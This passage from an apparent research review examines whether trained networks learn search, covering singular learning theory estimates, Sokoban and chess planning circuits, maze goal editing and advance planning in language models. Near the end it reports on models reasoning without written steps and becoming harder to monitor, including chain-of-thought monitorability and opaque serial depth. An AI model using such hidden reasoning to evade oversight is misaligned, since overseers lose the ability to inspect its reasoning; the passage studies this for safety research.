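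Cai also trained five small networks to recognize handwritten digits. At epoch 40, random differences between batches accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance. With that noise removed, the estimates fell in the middle of training and later rose in all five networks. The raw variance kept falling from epoch 40 to epoch 100, so it was misleading about the direction of change.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the largest check so far in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on the task of predicting the right closing bracket. They identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a bracket-matching circuit by removing or altering components. They then compared this circuit with local geometry at 154 points in training.

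With standard settings, the sampler moved weights by several times their own size and changed the model's predictions. Restricting the sampler more tightly kept the predictions intact, but the estimate then reflected the restriction instead of the loss. This casts doubt on the absolute values of estimates for models of this size, including those that Urdshals and colleagues compared with compressibility, unless someone checks how far the sampler moved the weights.

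Ji and colleagues instead used only parameter settings that kept the predictions almost unchanged. Within that region the loss was very nearly quadratic, so estimating λ amounted to counting the directions in which the loss curved. The count kept changing with the scale, because the curvatures ranged smoothly from large to tiny. Over the finest range of scales they examined, making the scale 100 times finer multiplied the count by about 16. A billion-parameter model may therefore have no single effective parameter count at the scales researchers can reach, and the ranking of two solutions might change with the scale.

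The final λ estimates ranked components by importance in much the same order as removing them did on the bracket task (correlation 0.64), but much less so on natural text containing brackets (0.16). Over training, changes in the fine-scale count correlated with changes in importance for components outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component mostly becomes more important by growing stronger along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't change the number of constrained directions.

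### The missing comparison of modular and non-modular networks

Even if the premise is true and the estimates are good, the question remains whether a modular network has a lower λ than a non-modular network that computes the same function. In the 2022 comments on johnswentworth's post, Bushnaq wrote that the group's experiments supported the idea that modularity means broader basins, but the comments give no figures and don't describe the networks. Bushnaq and colleagues still left the question open in 2024.

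Ji and colleagues estimated λ for the eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer, first separately and then together. The joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate ones. For a quadratic loss, the two are equal if the heads don't interact, and interaction can only lower the joint figure. The separate estimates were therefore close to additive, even though the heads partly back one another up. The small gap came from interaction, which here went with more freedom instead of less. But because the heads are parts of one network, the measurement can't be used to infer what λ would be if the same computation were arranged differently.

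A direct test could use the task from Clune and colleagues, which has a left and a right pattern in eight pixels, because there are only 256 possible inputs. One group of networks could train with a connection cost until left and right modules form, while another group with the same architecture trains without it. Both groups would then train without the cost until their losses match and their outputs agree on all 256 inputs. If the modules disappear during this second stage, that would already be evidence against the premise or against the advantage of modules.

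The estimates of λ should let every weight vary, including the weights between modules, because the dispute is largely over what these add. They should cover several loss scales and use only parameter settings that preserve the outputs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses one fixed loss function so that estimates are comparable across models trained with different settings, and the estimates here would need the same precaution.

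A second set of perhaps 100 ordinary runs, from random starts and without a connection cost, would test the premise. If λ is lower by 5 for the modular networks, then with 10,000 data points the posterior odds favor a modular solution over a non-modular one by $10^{20}$ to one. Training that sampled from the posterior would then produce modules in every run, unless non-modular solutions were enormously more numerous. An even split would point to other influences, and 80 modular runs out of 100 would suggest a real but weak bias toward modules. Repeating the runs with different learning rates and batch sizes would show whether the bias comes from the loss landscape or the optimizer. If the two groups turned out to have the same λ, as modular and mixed maps do in linear networks, the argument from modules would fail regardless of which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

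## Search and heuristics found inside trained networks

Researchers have read and edited the activations of networks that play games or write text to find out whether training produces search. An estimate of λ can't answer this because it doesn't show what a network computes. Three questions bear on Wentworth's argument: whether a network searches, whether it uses the same search for many goals, and whether changing a single internal variable changes the goal.

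Whether a trained network contains search depends on what counts as search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) list four components: a representation of states, a transition model that predicts where each action leads, a heuristic for deciding what to explore next, and a value function for choosing between plans. This is close to Vendrov's narrow sense of search.

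### Plans in a Sokoban network

The clearest case of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network with three convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every square. The network runs these layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It trained for two billion steps on 900,000 levels with four boxes each, receiving rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for each step. Nobody gave it the rules of the game or a planning algorithm.

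The network has too few weights to have memorized solutions to its training levels, though it could still have learned a set of heuristics. Storing a 50-move solution to each level, at two bits per move, would take 90 million bits, or roughly 80 for each of the network's million or so weights. The language models discussed earlier stored about two bits per parameter.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans in a similar network. Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions traced paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes abandoned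 a blocked route or sent a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

To test whether the plans control behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of the same size with random probes succeeded in 27.8% of levels for walking and 4.1% for pushing a box.

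Taufeeque and colleagues then worked out how the network stores and extends its plans. It has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them represent paths. One channel, for example, is high wherever a box will move down. Erasing what the 59 path channels carry over between steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

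The weights between path channels extend a plan by copying high activation to the next square in the same direction. Weaker weights start a turn. When a path runs into a wall, negative activation spreads back along it and erases it, which lets another path form. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

This network has at least a rudimentary version of all four components, so it does search. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that itself optimizes for some goal. The network also reuses its search heavily. The same weights extend paths for every box and target, and after the researchers multiplied them by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level although it had trained only on 10×10 ones. But much of this reuse comes from the architecture, since convolution repeats the same weights across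 the board and the loop repeats them over time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet agent, which has no loop, so the loop at least isn't essential for planning.

To run the network on larger boards, the researchers also had to replace its final block, which has about 800,000 weights and fits only the training size. The replacement, a readout with 135 parameters, predicts the original network's next action 77.9% of the time. This hints at a lot of redundancy in the final block. However, being able to remove weights doesn't imply that they can be varied without changing the network's behavior, and the readout's disagreement with the original on about 22% of actions is a large change.

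The evidence for a goal slot is weaker. Targets move from level to level, and the network tracks them in a few channels, so its search can handle many destinations. But it always pushes boxes onto targets, and the edits changed its routes, usually at several squares at once, without changing that aim. The preference for short routes doesn't seem to be stored in any variable. The network usually takes a short path because the path's two ends meet before a longer path is complete. Making the agent prefer long routes would therefore mean interfering with this process.

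The network also needs time to search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that it often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box. This fits Vendrov's view that computation, not the number of parameters, limits search.

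### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally runs a tree search around a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. It picks a move in a single pass and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned by imitating the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run.

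The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has a winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They changed each position slightly so that the best move was different, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into a run on the original, a technique called activation patching. Patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of 0.55. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

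Part of the mechanism is visible in the network's 360 attention heads, 78 of which attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's destination square, which should hide the consequences of that move. This lowered the log odds the network gave the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

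These heads probably also do simpler jobs, which would make them shared subroutines. They are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers, about five per layer, as expected if a network without loops needs a copy of a routine at each depth where it uses it. The experiment didn't test whether the heads are copies of one another.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 22 billion sequences of seven moves, so the network must ignore nearly all of them and rely mostly on heuristics to choose among them.

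*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned priors that override look-ahead. Leela therefore seems to mix search and heuristics, which puts it somewhere in the middle of Carlsmith's spectrum. Because it has only ever played to win, it provides no evidence on whether one search would serve several goals, and there is no reason to expect it to have a working slot.

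### A maze network with a movable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that learned to walk to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner in training. Researchers found something like an editable slot for the cheese's location, but did not find a search algorithm. They identified 11 channels that track where the cheese is, and editing one of them, channel 55, sent the network toward other squares. On 13×13 mazes, the normalized probability of the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 with only that channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so other circuits must track it as well.

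One channel therefore gave most of the control that all 11 gave together. The experiment didn't show that the network compares routes. A network can be retargetable without searching, as in the earlier example of a matrix that turns goals into control settings.

However, the edit may have changed the network's goal, or only its record of where the cheese is. The target channels in Sokoban are ambiguous in the same way. Writing a new goal into an AI, as Wentworth proposes, would require a variable that determines what the network seeks, not just where it looks. A cleaner test would be to train a network on mazes with several kinds of object and a changing instruction about which one to reach, then edit its internal record of the instruction while leaving its record of the objects' locations unchanged.

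### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that language models solve simple arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", even though they train on a far wider range of tasks than game-playing networks do, which should favor general mechanisms. Individual neurons respond to patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that match. Many of these neurons together produce the correct answer, without a step-by-step procedure for adding.

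A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose the answer is 158. One neuron raises the score of every answer from 150 to 159, another raises every answer that ends in 8, and only 158 gets both. With 100 range neurons and ten last-digit neurons, a network would be able to single out any answer below 1,000, so 110 neurons would replace 1,000 stored answers. Because each rule serves many problems, a collection of heuristics can reuse its parts extensively, as design B does in the comparison of three designs.

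The addition circuits don't search, and they have operands in place of a planner's goal. They are evidence against the idea that varied training always leads to one clean, general procedure. They are weaker evidence about planning, because simple addition never requires choosing between plans.

### Words and steps planned in advance

In 2025 Anthropic found a simple kind of planning in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was writing the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the model already represented "rabbit" internally at the line break and wrote the second line to lead up to it. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

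This is close to changing a goal by editing one variable, though the goal is one word and lasts for one line. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes an even smaller case. To answer "An astronomer" instead of "A astronomer", a model has to choose the noun before it writes the article. Neither example requires the model to compare complete plans.

Later studies examined how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It counts a model as planning only if a representation of the target word forms early and the words in between then adapt to it, and it reports evidence of both. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applied a similar standard to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that planning increased with model size. The models that planned had features for a coming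 word such as "accountant", and these features caused them to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

Researchers may be able to read a plan from a network that doesn't use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates places where a probe can predict the coming rhyme from places where swapping in the activations from another couplet changes the rhyme. Only the second kind could serve as a slot. The distinction also matters in the Sokoban work, where earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, and editing through those probes worked less well than editing the path channels directly.

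The closest thing to a goal slot in a language model comes from a study of coding. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examined models as they wrote programs in several steps and found "goal heads", attention heads that encode the next step, such as "merging the two halves", several tokens before the model starts writing the code for it. This encoding is more abstract than a prediction of the next few tokens. The same heads can encode many different steps, as a general goal slot should.

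But a coding step is a subgoal, and a model with a slot for subgoals doesn't necessarily have one for its final goal. Even for subgoals, the decisive test is to write a different step into these heads and see whether the model carries it out competently. If the edit only garbles the model's code, the heads' activity reflects the plan more than it controls it.

Some evidence of reuse also comes from larger models. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Larger models may therefore build fewer separate circuits for the same concept, though we can't infer their learning coefficients from the proportion of features they share.

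These results show that language models choose a word or a step in advance and act on that choice. A good heuristic could do the same, so none of them establishes that a model compares several complete plans before it writes anything.

### Search in one pass and search across text

A language model can search in its activations, within a single pass through its layers, or in the text it writes, where each new token starts another pass through the same parameters.

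Fixed depth limits a single pass less than one might think. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer with $k$ layers can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps in a graph. That is 33 steps with eight layers and 4,097 with 15. Growth of this kind is possible because look-ups can build on one another. If every point has a record of what lies two steps ahead, then looking up the record of *that* point gives what lies four steps ahead, and the next look-up gives eight.

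However, looking far along one path is easier than choosing between many. In addition, the construction is for graph search, where the possible moves are explicit, and models learned it from carefully chosen examples of written reasoning. A model that also had to work out the consequences of each action would need more layers to do so.

Writing out the steps of a search removes much of the difficulty. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out several search algorithms exactly if its earlier steps are in the text. At each step, it reads what it has explored so far and chooses what to explore next. A search with 100 steps needs no more layers than one with ten, but the width of the activations in this construction grows with the number of steps and branches. With 100 steps and three branches at each, the model has to distinguish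 up to 301 states.

The argument that compactness favors search is therefore strongest for models that write out their reasoning. But these models usually get their goal from the prompt, so being able to change the goal there doesn't show that the network itself has a separate part that stores it.

Written reasoning also changes what a model's activations encode. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grid worlds. The model's activations encoded a rough map that included its own position and the goal's. Before the model reasoned in writing, they also encoded longer plans, but afterward they mainly encoded the next action. Irrelevant cues that resembled goals still biased the model's behavior, which one wouldn't expect from a search that reads its goal from a single, isolated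 representation.

Models can now do much more without written steps. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

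*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon on a broader set of tasks at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra did especially well on tasks that need many steps in sequence, including puzzles and chains of look-ups. Earlier models with 8 billion parameters had struggled with two-step look-ups, but Astra's results show that this was not a permanent limit on what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

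These scores suggest that hidden search is more feasible, but better heuristics could produce the same answers, so the scores don't show which algorithm a model uses. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. An architecture that allows more sequential computation leaves more room for both search and elaborate heuristics.

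Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies report their models' opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation a model can do without writing down an intermediate result. This would give an upper bound on how long a hidden search could run. Researchers would still have to examine activations to find out whether a model is running such a search, as they did with networks that play Sokoban.

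### What produced the search

The Sokoban network shows that ordinary training can produce search, but not that degeneracy was the reason. Heuristics alone are likely to fail on many unfamiliar levels, so search probably has the lower loss, which with enough data would outweigh even a higher λ. Convolution and repeated layers also suit an algorithm that extends paths square by square. Leela has another explanation, since it was trained on the output of a search. Researchers chose both games because planning helps in them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often training produces search.

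No published study appears to have compared the λ of a search with that of a set of heuristics. The closest is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which extends the free energy formula to networks that learn from rewards by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In a grid world, regret fell in sudden steps during training, and the estimated λ rose at the same points, so better policies needed a larger effective number of parameters. The study didn't classify the policies by whether they searched.

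Sokoban would suit this comparison because researchers already know which channels hold the plans. They could train a second network with the same architecture to copy the planner's moves, with a penalty on any activation that predicts moves far in advance. If the second network matched the planner on new levels, estimates of λ for the two networks would show which solution is more degenerate. If it couldn't match the planner however long it trained, search would more likely have emerged because it reaches lower loss, and degeneracy might have played no part.
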